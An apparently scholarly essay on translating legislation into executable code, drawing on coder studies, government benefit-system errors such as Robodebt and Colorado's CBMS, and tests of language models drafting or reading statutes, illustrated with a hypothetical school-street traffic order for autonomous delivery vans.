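The coders also differed over what the Act requires. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations, while the third encoded them as plain statements and so omitted the duty that "shall" imposes. Of the rules that Witt and colleagues print, only one coder's cover how substantial the copied part is, though the others may have dealt with it elsewhere.

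None of these percentages measures whether the code is right. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, an Australian court considered "research" and "study" separately, so a coder who merges them into one term risks departing from the law. If all three coders had agreed at a meeting to use the merged term, their similarity would have gone up, but they would all have run the same risk.

Witt and colleagues propose a separate process for correctness, called legal alignment. The coders read the provision in the context of the whole Act, consider Parliament's purpose and any relevant case law, and then return to its wording. After encoding the provision, they run test cases whose expected answers come from sources such as court decisions. The experiment included only preliminary tests against selected cases, so there is no figure for how often the code was correct.

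Some questions depend so heavily on the circumstances of a case that nobody can settle them in advance, such as whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged the work it used. Witt and colleagues call this "factual indeterminacy". Earlier judgments help with the meaning of the words, but somebody still has to make findings about the particular report. Australian courts can't advise coders beforehand, because the constitution lets them hear a matter only if an actual right, duty or liability is at stake. The coders flagged these questions with the same asterisk used for "access to premises" in the Mill Lane code.

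Factual indeterminacy differs from open texture, where the scope of a word is unsettled. Even if a court settled the meaning of "directed by a constable", someone would still have to decide whether a particular constable was waving at the van or the cyclist behind it.

### From statute to flowchart to program

Witt and colleagues repeated the common advice that encoding teams need both lawyers and programmers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *Code-ifying the Law* by giving fifteen teams the same extract from the US Bankruptcy Code. Five teams were a single programmer, four were two programmers, and six were a programmer and a law student. The programmers were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience. Each team had up to five hours to build a web page that predicts, from people's answers about their debts, whether the extract applies to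 them. The researchers recorded the screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds.

The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. Paragraph (4) covers debts from fraud, embezzlement and similar wrongs, and paragraph (5) covers child support and alimony. Paragraph (8) covers student loans, unless requiring repayment would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. All courts treat these as different types of debt and assess each separately.

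Only two of the fifteen tools had that structure, one from the nine programmer-only teams and one from the six mixed teams. The other thirteen teams got this part of the extract wrong, even though it was the clear part and many scholars advise governments to encode only law whose meaning is clear.

One mixed team's conversation shows how an error can enter the code. A debtor might owe money for embezzlement and also have a student loan. Under the statute, the embezzlement debt survives, but the student loan may be cancelled if repaying it would cause undue hardship. The law student first explained that if the answer to question one is yes, the section applies "and we're done". The programmer repeated this back as an instruction to go on to question two. To prevent such confusion, the law student drew a flowchart. Anyone who reported a fraud debt was told that it could not be discharged, and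 the path ended there, so the debtor in this example would never have reached the question about student loans.

Reduced to code, an error of this kind looks like this:

```
if fraudDebt:         report "cannot be discharged"
else if supportDebt:  report "cannot be discharged"
else if studentLoan:  ask about undue hardship
```

The correct version has no "else":

```
if fraudDebt:    report "fraud debt cannot be discharged"
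if supportDebt:  report "support debt cannot be discharged"
if studentLoan:  ask about undue hardship
```

The flowchart turned the statute's list into a sequence that stops at the first match. Escher and colleagues could not tell whether the law student had misunderstood the law or failed to specify it fully, because the student never explained the design. The programmer then departed from the flowchart, removing some of its messages and connections and adding others. When a test produced an error, the programmer tried slightly different inputs, saw no error and said the tool had "worked completely fine". The law student accepted this, and the two submitted a tool whose structure was still wrong.

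Programmers without a lawyer tended to go wrong earlier, when they read the statute. Several teams decided that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right, "but that seems like what it's saying." Programmers spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, while law students spent about thirty-one.

The two successful teams discussed the law at length. One was a pair of programmers. The first proposed that the paragraphs depended on one another, but the second looked up the citation, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center and talked the first out of it. The other was a mixed team, in which the law student read court decisions aloud, asked the programmer to explain what each file did, and eventually wrote the design in pseudocode, a rough program in ordinary words. The other mixed teams mostly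 split the work and did their parts separately. "I'm doing no code," one law student said. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

Adding a law student did not noticeably reduce errors. Five of six mixed teams failed, compared with eight of nine other teams. The experiment shows that putting a lawyer on the team is not enough to prevent errors, but it is too small to show that lawyers make no difference. Even if half of all such mixed teams could get the structure right, a sample of six would contain at most one success about 11% of the time.

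### What the teams did with "undue hardship"

The mixed teams did behave differently when they reached the vague part of the extract. Most American courts judge "undue hardship" by the Brunner standard, named after a 1987 case. Debtors must prove that repaying would leave them unable to maintain a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use a more lenient standard and weigh all the circumstances.

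None of the nine programmer-only teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six copied it into a question and left users to decide whether it described them. Two used the Americans with Disabilities Act's definition, which concerns hardship to employers. One dropped the phrase and treated every student debt as impossible to cancel. Three of the teams found the Brunner standard in their research, but none used it.

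All six mixed teams saw the problem. One declined to encode the phrase and referred users to a lawyer. The other five rewrote the courts' standards to make them more precise, which also made them harsher. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people who live above it. Another team asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been kinder, allowing debtors a small pleasure such as watching television or keeping a pet.

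One law student explained the changes by saying that otherwise "we won't be able to code it". The student was mistaken, because a program can report that a question is open and pass it to a person, as the sixth team's tool did. The law students knew little about programming and assumed it required clear-cut categories, so they changed the law to create them.

A developer could easily do the same to the Mill Lane rule by replacing "access to premises", which is awkward to encode, with "has a delivery address in the lane". That test would turn away a resident's own driverless car on its way home. The narrower wording at least keeps vehicles out of a street full of children, because the term belongs to an exception. Narrowing a term in the ban itself can let vehicles in. If the developer defines "school day" as a weekday in term time and the school opens one Saturday, the van will drive in.

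### Students, short sessions and missing tests

These experiments can be criticized because none of the participants was a professional doing a professional job. Escher and colleagues partly concede this, and caution against applying their results to companies with large budgets, long schedules and standard engineering practices. But they argue that the conditions resemble those at non-profits and hackathons, whose tools do reach the public, and that professionals learned their habits of thought on the same kinds of courses as the participants. They also cite research which found that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to bid lower.

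No team ran out of time either. All of them finished within four and a half hours, and the average was about three. This answers the objection that a deadline caused the errors, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that a longer project would have included a review by someone else.

Professional testing might well have caught the bankruptcy error, since a single test with two kinds of debt exposes it. But whoever writes that test has to know that the debts are separate. Every team tested its tool, and a programmer who has misread the statute will expect the wrong answer and accept it as correct.

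When Merigoux and colleagues showed French lawyers a piece of Catala code, fifteen minutes of questions and answers greatly improved the lawyers' understanding of it, but many still would not certify that it did exactly what the law requires and nothing more. They think this was because the lawyers were unfamiliar with the American tax provision it implemented, and expect that lawyers who know the law and have some training in Catala could be more confident. Their own encoding of French family benefits, which exposed an error in the government's simulator, suggests that a skilled team can do far better than the students did, though that team had designed the language and had an existing program to compare with.

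Small samples are a more serious weakness. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that three coders are too few to support general conclusions. The speed-limit experiment had 52 programmers, and its central result does not depend much on their inexperience, because a veteran engineer would also have to decide whether two minutes of speeding is one offence or several. A car manufacturer is likely to make the same kinds of mistake, though probably less often than thirteen times out of fifteen.

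The participants' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their tools. Of the nineteen programmers in the bankruptcy experiment, sixteen would have put their tool on a public legal advice site, and fifteen would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. None of the six law students would have let clerks do so, and neither would two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners. One of those two programmers was on the only mixed team that got the structure right.

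### A developer who encodes rules alone

A developer working alone to encode traffic orders for a fleet of vans is in much the same position as the five solo programmers in the bankruptcy experiment, none of whom produced a correct structure. The developer's job is harder in one way, because most of the programmer-only tools left the user to decide what "undue hardship" meant, and there may be nobody in the van to decide what "access to premises" means. The developer has to choose a reading in advance, or have the van stay out and send the question to a person.

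Such a developer should have a lawyer write the test cases and expected answers before seeing any code. The cases should combine facts, because the bankruptcy tools failed on people with more than one debt. For Mill Lane, they might include a resident whom a constable waves back, a van that entered at 08:14 and is still there at 08:30, and a morning when the school calendar will not load. If the developer narrows a vague term, the code should label that choice as company policy, as it should the rule for a missing calendar.

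A company, like a government, would benefit from a second, independent encoding of the law. It should compare the two programs' results in each test case, because terms and rules that look quite different can still give the same answer. Whenever the results conflict, a lawyer should review the passage of law involved.

Two matching programs are weak evidence of a correct translation if both authors are programmers who read only the text. Several of the bankruptcy teams, working separately, wrongly concluded that a student loan wipes out a fraud debt, so comparing their programs would not have revealed that error.

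## Translation errors in government systems

The students' bankruptcy tools never advised a real debtor, but governments have put programs with similar faults into daily use, and some wrongly billed people or cut off their benefits for years. These faults are translation errors, in which an encoded rule does something different from what the provision requires. A program can also apply a correct rule to a wrong fact. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a US system for tracing parents who owe child support that identified the wrong man as owing $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the authorities of the mistake. Such mix-ups come from similar names in the records, so a perfect encoding of the law would not prevent them.

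### Rules that no legislature made

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. According to Citron, the tables contained more than 900 incorrect rules over the next two and a half years. Citron cites the notes that the state issued with its corrections, so the count leaves out any errors that nobody had found.

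In the best-known error, the program displayed a question about whether a food stamp applicant was a "beggar" when a caseworker recorded that the person was homeless. Neither federal nor state policy mentioned beggars. Federal law gives homeless people certain advantages, such as deductions from income, and treats people as homeless for up to ninety days while they stay in somebody else's home. It is unclear whether the answer changed anyone's benefits, because the system kept no record of the steps behind a decision.

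Other invented rules did obvious harm. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying limits on income and assets that no law authorised. It refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It also stopped food stamps for people with drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed this only if a court had found that they misused food stamps.

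Colorado's system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. These rates include mistakes of every kind, not only translation errors. The state had tried the system for only twenty days in a few counties, and EDS had not tested whether the rules matched the policy.

According to a class action filed in 2007, California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people for missing an annual review that the law did not require of them.

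An invented rule can also have no effect on the result. Pennsylvania's website has a screening tool called "Do I Qualify?", which predicts whether a household can get various benefits. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, found that anyone who asked it about cash assistance had to answer an insulting question about whether each female member of the household between ten and sixty had undergone an operation that prevents pregnancy. They could find no such condition in the state's cash assistance manual. When they changed the answer from "yes" to "no" for 9,074 test households, the predictions stayed the same.

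An autonomous agent might get stuck if its software needs information that the law does not require. For example, if a programmer adds a permit number to the inputs for the Mill Lane order, which never mentions permits, a van without a permit number may stop at the corner and wait for one.

### An average in place of the facts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The scheme known as Robodebt looked for past overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax office figures, spreading it evenly across the year, and comparing the result with the income the person had reported.

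Suppose that, under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student works for the first half of the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. The job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights the student earns nothing and correctly receives the full $600. The tax office records $26,000 in earnings for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

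| In each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The student owes nothing and receives a demand for $5,525.

Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount all year, so testing it only on people with steady jobs would have revealed no fault. It can also miss real debts. If someone is on benefit all year and earns $300 every other fortnight, their benefit should fall by $75 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $975 in total. But their earnings average $150 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit. If they had never reported the earnings, the scheme would have missed the overpayment.

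Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in The Conversation that averaging was particularly inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He found the method completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. In its preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

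The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The New Daily puts the class action settlement at $1.2 billion, while Witt and colleagues put it at more than $1.8 billion. In the 2021 settlement judgment, which Witt and colleagues quote, the court called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

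### Missing conditions

Pennsylvania's screening tool also left out conditions in the law. When the state decides whether a family qualifies for food stamps, it must ignore the earnings of a child aged seventeen or under who attends school and lives with a parent. One of Escher and Banovic's test families had two parents who earned $39,000 between them and a sixteen-year-old who earned $5,000. The limit for a family of four was $41,200, so the family qualified on the parents' income. The tool rejected the family, but accepted it when a researcher changed the teenager's earnings to zero.

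The tool had no question about foster children, who qualify for free school meals whatever the household earns, so it classified all sixteen test families that qualified only through a foster child as ineligible. It also classified a family of five with an income of $828,500 as eligible for free or cheaper meals, although the limit was $55,815.

The tool did worst on subsidised child care, which Pennsylvania offers to families that earn less than twice the federal poverty line and have a child who needs supervision, if the parents work or have a disability. Escher and Banovic submitted 68,983 households, of which at least 3,198 qualified, and the tool rejected every one.

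Sometimes a menu omits an option that the law allows. In 2005, people in Florida could apply for public assistance only online, and had to choose their status from a list. State law allowed relatives raising a child to claim on the child's behalf, but the list had no entry for them. Citron notes that staff could not override this, because there was no other way to apply. The state later settled a lawsuit and agreed to add the option.

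### An amendment that nobody coded

Seven years after Robodebt began, Australia made a different kind of error. Job seekers there must attend appointments and apply for jobs in return for their payments. Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

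The change in the program should have looked something like this:

```
before:  if persistentFailure and no reasonableExcuse:  cancel payment
after:   if persistentFailure and no reasonableExcuse:  ask an official whether to cancel
```

Nobody made the decision. When an official recorded a final failure without a reasonable excuse, the software still cancelled the payment automatically. Officials did not consider the new question either, because their procedures had not changed.

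The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the error to a misunderstanding inside the employment department. The policy team assumed the lawyers drafting the amendment knew the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. The department told the Ombudsman that it had not planned any system changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice.

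The error affected 964 people. Some of them might have lost their payments anyway, since the law still allowed cancellation. Nobody can say how many, because no official considered their circumstances at the time.

### Mistakes and deliberate choices

Witt and colleagues are too generous when they write that the legal errors in Robodebt were "inadvertently encoded". The Royal Commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, as The New Daily reported. Numerous tribunal decisions also rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money.

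The programmers may well have coded the averaging exactly as instructed. If so, officials departed from the law when they chose the method, and finding the error required comparing the program with the statute rather than with its specification.

A 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte blamed programmers for misinterpreting policy in Colorado's benefit system. This seems to be the usual pattern in American benefit systems, where wrong rules were introduced "more often by mistake or inattention", according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). But leaving a known mistake uncorrected is a choice. Newspapers reported in 2005 that Colorado's system was wrongly cutting off cancer patients, and the state took about two years to correct the rule.

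Some features of government systems hurt claimants without being translation errors. Under Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, new claimants wait five weeks for money while an automated system assesses them. Columbia Journalism Review cites this as a harm that is closer to a feature than a glitch. People can object to the wait as policy, but the software works as the department designed it.

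Officials may also change a policy to suit the software. Citron cites a Massachusetts legal aid specialist who said that the state's technology staff had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate. No audit of the code would detect this, because the program matches the rule.

Pennsylvania's missing question about foster children is harder to classify. A screening tool has to be shorter than the full application, so the designers may have left the question out on purpose. Escher and Banovic accept that such tools must simplify, but they argue that a tool that does not ask about an exception should treat anyone who might qualify for it as eligible, because filling in an unnecessary form is less harmful to a family than going without food or medical care.

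The difference matters because the remedies differ. A programmer can correct a mistake once the responsible official acknowledges it. When officials defend what the code does, as they did with Robodebt, the people affected need a court or a change of minister.

### How the errors came to light

| Error | People affected | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's limits for cancer patients | No figure | Until March 2007 | Newspapers had reported it by May 2005 |
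| Robodebt's averaging | More than 400,000 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Public critics by the end of 2016, tribunals, and then the Federal Court |
| Pennsylvania's child care predictions | No figure for real users | Present in September 2019 | Academic researchers |
| Australia's missed amendment | 964 | April 2022 to July 2024 | The department itself, which then delayed before stopping the cancellations |

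The Ombudsman found that quality assurance at both agencies responsible for the job seekers' payments had missed the unlawful cancellations. Checking individual cases might not have been enough, because any single cancellation could have been lawful. A better check would have been to count how often officials had used their new power to spare someone, which they had never done.

Colorado's system and a similar one in Texas had no audit trail, which is a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a worker looking at a refusal could not tell whether a colleague had typed in the wrong income or the program contained the wrong limit. Claimants knew even less, and one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

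Outsiders can find errors without seeing the code. Pennsylvania refused to release its source code, so Escher and Banovic tested the website from the outside in four steps:

1. They built realistic households from census data, and estimated the few details that the census lacked.
2. A script typed each household into the website and saved the prediction.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science encoded the eligibility rules independently, from hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals.
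4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the disagreements.

The third step could also introduce translation errors. Escher and Banovic reduced that risk by writing two versions of some rules, one too strict and one too generous. For food stamps, the strict version accepted 21,568 households and the generous one 26,945. The website accepted 21,071, all of which both versions also accepted, so it wrongly rejected at least 497 households. For child care, where the website rejected everyone, they also entered ten eligible households by hand to check that their script was not at fault.

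This method needs only inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a system that has no written rules to inspect. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. The method works best for rules with clear limits. It can't prove that a system is correct, because an error may affect only households that nobody thought to test.

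Hearings can also expose errors, but American law makes this difficult. Courts decide what kind of hearing a person is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. If an expert would charge $30,000 to explain the code in a dispute over $2,000 of benefits, a court would probably refuse to allow the expense. Citron argues that this calculation is wrong for software, because correcting the code helps everyone affected by the same rule. If the rule affects 1,000 people, the expert costs $30 per person.

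Errors can take a long time to fix even after they are found. While they waited for corrections, Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to make the program produce the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million over errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The system was still in use in December 2025. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) calculates that the state has paid Deloitte between $30 million and $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update it.

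### The same errors in autonomous agents

A wrong rule in Colorado's tables applied across the state, whereas a misreading by one caseworker affects only that caseworker's files. Vans that load the same code likewise all have the same errors. A single update could correct every van, if somebody notices the error and has the authority to issue the update.

Many caseworkers in Colorado were dismayed by the question about beggars, and their workarounds show that they often knew the right answer. But large numbers of wrong decisions still got through in Colorado, California and Texas, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when there are signs that it is wrong. A delivery van has no caseworker, so its decisions are reviewed only if the operator's staff check the logs afterwards.

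People who lose a benefit have a strong reason to complain, although complaints alone did not stop Robodebt. The incentives around a van are worse, because its operator will probably investigate code that is too strict and wastes time, but has little reason to question code that is too lax and lets the vans arrive sooner. Lax code endangers the children in the lane, who receive no notice of a decision and have nothing to appeal against. Somebody other than the operator should therefore test for missing prohibitions. Escher and Banovic's method would suit this. The tester would generate thousands of realistic trips, run them through the van's software, and compare the results with an independent encoding of the order.

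Benefits tools and autonomous vans also differ in which mistake is safer. A benefits tool should encourage people to apply when their eligibility is unclear, but a van should normally stay out when it is unclear whether a restriction applies. Refusal is not a safe default for a benefits agency, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without food or medicine. Inaction is not always safe for the van either. If it is already in the lane and blocking an ambulance, staying there may be the worst option.

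An important part of the comparison fails, however. Benefit systems decide what other people are entitled to, and their decisions take effect even when they are wrong. Elderly Californians could not collect their prescriptions because of errors in the state's software. That is why American law requires notice and a chance to be heard. A van's software decides only what the van will do. If it wrongly concludes that entry is lawful, the order still forbids entry and nobody's rights have changed. On the other hand, Australia could cancel Robodebt's debts and return the money, while no refund undoes a collision. (An agent that screens tenants or refuses refunds for a company does decide about other people, and the benefits cases apply to it much more directly.)

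Missed amendments are a danger for every kind of agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Robodebt as a warning and proposes a system that would check each of an agent's actions against the law in force at that moment. It lists testing the system in practice among the open questions. Such a system could help a van that still has last month's version of an order. It would not necessarily have helped the Australian department, which had the current law because its own lawyers had drafted it, but had no one who saw that changing "must" to "may" meant changing the program.

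## Language models as translators and readers of law

A language model might have detected that Australia's amendment called for a change in the program. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they can translate a statute into code in minutes. The company behind an autonomous agent could use a model to draft the encoded rule in advance, and a fixed program would then apply that rule to every case. Alternatively, the agent could carry the text of the law instead of code and use a model to determine from it whether each action is legal.

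### Drafting code for a fixed program

In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger note that a person needs hours to turn one section of tax law into code, and that the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. They tested whether models could take over some of this work in Catala, the language designed for statutes. They used 591 French provisions, on subjects such as housing benefit and inheritance, that lawyers and computer scientists had already translated by hand. They gave a model the text of a provision and the Catala definitions it would need, and the model had to write the rule. They kept 89 of the provisions for the final test.

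GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, was probably not trained on any Catala. Given no examples, it wrote grammatical Catala in only 2.2% of its answers. Given sixteen examples, chosen for their similarity to the provision in question, it did so in 88.8%. The team also trained smaller open models on 416 of the provisions, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reached 93.3%.

The study measured how closely each answer resembled the human translation. On CodeBLEU, a common measure for this, the Qwen model scored 61.2 out of 100. Grammatical code can still be wrong, and the study did not run any of the code on test cases.

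In one answer, the Qwen model copied a housing benefit amount of €8,181 correctly but got the dates wrong. The human version applies from 1 January 2023 until 1 October, while the model's version runs to 31 December. The program would have used an expired amount for three months, although nearly every character of the code matched. If another provision set a new amount from October, Catala would find two rules applying at once and stop, which might expose the mistake. Elsewhere, a model lost points for writing "up to and including 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May", which means the same.

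Some of the wrong dates can hardly be blamed on the model, because the provision it had to translate did not contain them. Omitting an exception that is in the text is harder to excuse. For one French provision, the generated code left out a clause beginning "except in the case of", added a date condition that the text did not mention, and was ungrammatical. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest in their discussion that such code could go into production after moderate edits, but in their list of limitations they are more careful and do not claim that anyone can use it as it is. The more careful statement is the safer guide, since nobody ran the code.

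The scores are out of date, because OpenAI has released several stronger generations since GPT-4.1 and larger models generally did better in the test. The measure is still weak, though. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had a model translate the data breach laws of 13 American states into Python, and the code passed 89.4% of their tests. But the tests check whether the code identifies the right parts of a provision, such as who has a duty and on what condition. Code could pass all of them and still be unable to determine whether a particular company must tell its customers about a breach.

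*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses a better test. It compares generated decision models with 95 that people had built by hand from the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, looking at both their structure and the outcomes they give. Each measure revealed differences that the other missed. Language models sometimes left out parts that people had included only by convention, which made the structure less similar without making the code wrong.

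The Dutch study also found that structural similarity rose by 37 to 54% when the researchers told the model which inputs and outputs the code should have. The Australian copyright coders' work became more alike for much the same reason, after they agreed on a list of terms. A council could therefore help every later translator, human or machine, by publishing the list of inputs for the Mill Lane order, even if it never published any code.

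### Code that runs but means something else

Language models sometimes write code that runs but gets the rule wrong. This is much worse than when they call a function that does not exist, which is harmless because the program crashes and somebody fixes it. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) describes asking the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code, running the results and accepting all four. Three were wrong, and Wiles discovered this only when preparing the paper for publication.

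One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model's code fetched live orbital data and calculated a distance, but the function it used measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude. The code would therefore treat a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero metres away.

Another rule obliged a manager's secretary to write the manager's duties in a diary. The model added a test for a man called Dave and commented that no duty should arise because Dave was not a manager. The code never checked whether anyone was a manager, so it reported that Dave's secretary did have a duty. The expected and wrong answers were next to each other on the screen, but Wiles did not notice the mismatch and the model did not flag it.

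The third faulty rule required people to leave a room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. The code required everyone to leave, but it still passed three of its four tests because three of the four people were supposed to leave.

The same thing could easily happen with Mill Lane. Suppose a model writes the condition for the restricted hours like this:

```
restrictedHours = (08:15 <= utc_time <= 09:15)
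```

Computers often keep time in UTC, which matches British time in winter but is an hour behind it in summer. On a June morning at 08:40, the van's program would read 07:40 and find no restriction. Testing the code in January would not reveal the error.

Wiles does not estimate an error rate, and four rules, one old model and a single judge would not be enough to do so. Newer models would very likely avoid some of these mistakes. The study is more useful as evidence of how much review can miss, because a motivated author who ran the code and looked at the output still missed three out of four errors.

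*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a trial with a much newer model, a customised ChatGPT-5. The text was Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. A single prompt led the model through five stages, from searching for related provisions to writing a Prolog program. The team could then convert the program into PROLEG, a version of Prolog designed for legal rules and their exceptions. Lawyers reviewed the rules and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

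The lawyers found that the model had reproduced much of the article's structure but changed some of its meaning. Article 7(4) of the GDPR requires courts to consider whether a company made its service conditional on consent to unnecessary data processing. The model turned this factor into an absolute rule that made any such consent invalid. It also omitted the requirement that processing before a contract must happen at the customer's request, so a company could have started it on its own initiative.

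The lawyers also objected that the model had narrowed "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, when the term might cover property. This criticism is debatable, because Recital 46 of the GDPR describes the interest as one essential for somebody's life, and the prompt had told the model to consult the recitals. The example shows how hard it is to mark this kind of work, and the study gives no accuracy score. The model also collected slightly different related provisions when given the same prompt and article again.

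Automatic checks can catch some faults before a lawyer sees them. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests, which works roughly as follows:

1. It splits a document into paragraphs and looks for those that contain duties or prohibitions.
2. A model fills in a form for each rule, with fields for who must comply, the conditions, the exceptions and the evidence of compliance.
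3. A second prompt asks a model to look for gaps and conflicts in the form, and another asks for the smallest repair.
4. A logic solver can then search for rules that contradict each other, and the pipeline merges duplicates.

They ran it on parts of the EU's AI Act, American guidance on AI risk, the American medical privacy rule known as HIPAA, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. This cost about $20, compared with tens of hours of work for human annotators.

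The pipeline found between 71% and 76% of the passages in which people had found rules in three of the documents, and 55% in the AI Act. The contents of the forms matched the human versions less well, with an average similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues' claim that the generated rules closely match strong human baselines is therefore much truer of locating the rules than of stating them.

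Their comparison of two small OpenAI models shows progress. For the field that states what a rule requires, similarity to the human version rose from 0.40 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.54 with the newer GPT-5-mini, before any of the extra checks. The remaining faults included lost qualifiers and mishandled nested exceptions. The models also tended to blur "may", "should" and "shall", the sort of difference over which Australia's job seekers lost their payments.

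Amendments add another difficulty, because the model has to start from the current text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (November 2026) cites a test in which models had to work amendments into German statutes and produced exactly the right text in only half of the single steps. An exact match is a strict standard, and a missing comma may do no harm. But a model that starts from outdated wording will encode a rule that is no longer in force, however good its code. The paper itself grades executable rules against official records that the encoders did not write, which is a sensible way to catch misreadings shared by the rules and their tests.

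### The case for skipping the translation

Perhaps nobody needs to encode the law at all. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that current models can already read statutes and reason about them "with some reliability", and can use search tools to look up cases and recent changes. Future agents should therefore be able to find the applicable law, follow changes in it and consult a lawyer when a question is hard. They consider much legal scholarship on the subject outdated because it assumes that computers cannot interpret ordinary legal language. Earlier writers therefore imagined programmers "hard-coding" a small, fixed set of rules into a machine before its release.

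On this view, designers should give an agent a general disposition to obey the law instead of a list of commands. The main advantage is that the agent could follow a wider range of rules, including in situations nobody foresaw. A van with an encoded traffic order can apply only that order, whereas a model that reads ordinary text could also take account of the criminal law, a new judgment or a handwritten notice on a gate.

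The proposal is modest. It concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, not the agents of early 2025, which the article calls brittle and unreliable. It would let an agent take some legal risks, and it gives foundational law, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, priority over niche rules. An hour-long closure of one street is a very niche rule, so a supporter of the proposal could accept code for Mill Lane.

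Recent results support the claim about reading. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave several models the text of a requirement from the British Nationality Act, which a student took a summer to encode in 1983, along with facts about an applicant. The models had to decide whether the applicant met the requirement. Every model scored 100% on 56 cases about the "Life in the UK" test. On 43 harder cases about knowledge of English, three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, again made no mistakes, while GPT-5-nano, a very cheap model, scored 49%.

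### Exceptions to exceptions

The same models did worse when exceptions had exceptions of their own. Simpson and colleagues invented a statute on spacecraft crews, in which a pilot normally needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. Written as one condition, a pilot qualifies on this point if:

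> (500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not on an orbital mission) or (1,000 hours)

A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two alternatives but meets the third, and so qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this case wrong every time. They seemed to treat the exemption for experience as also depending on age. GPT-5.4 answered correctly.

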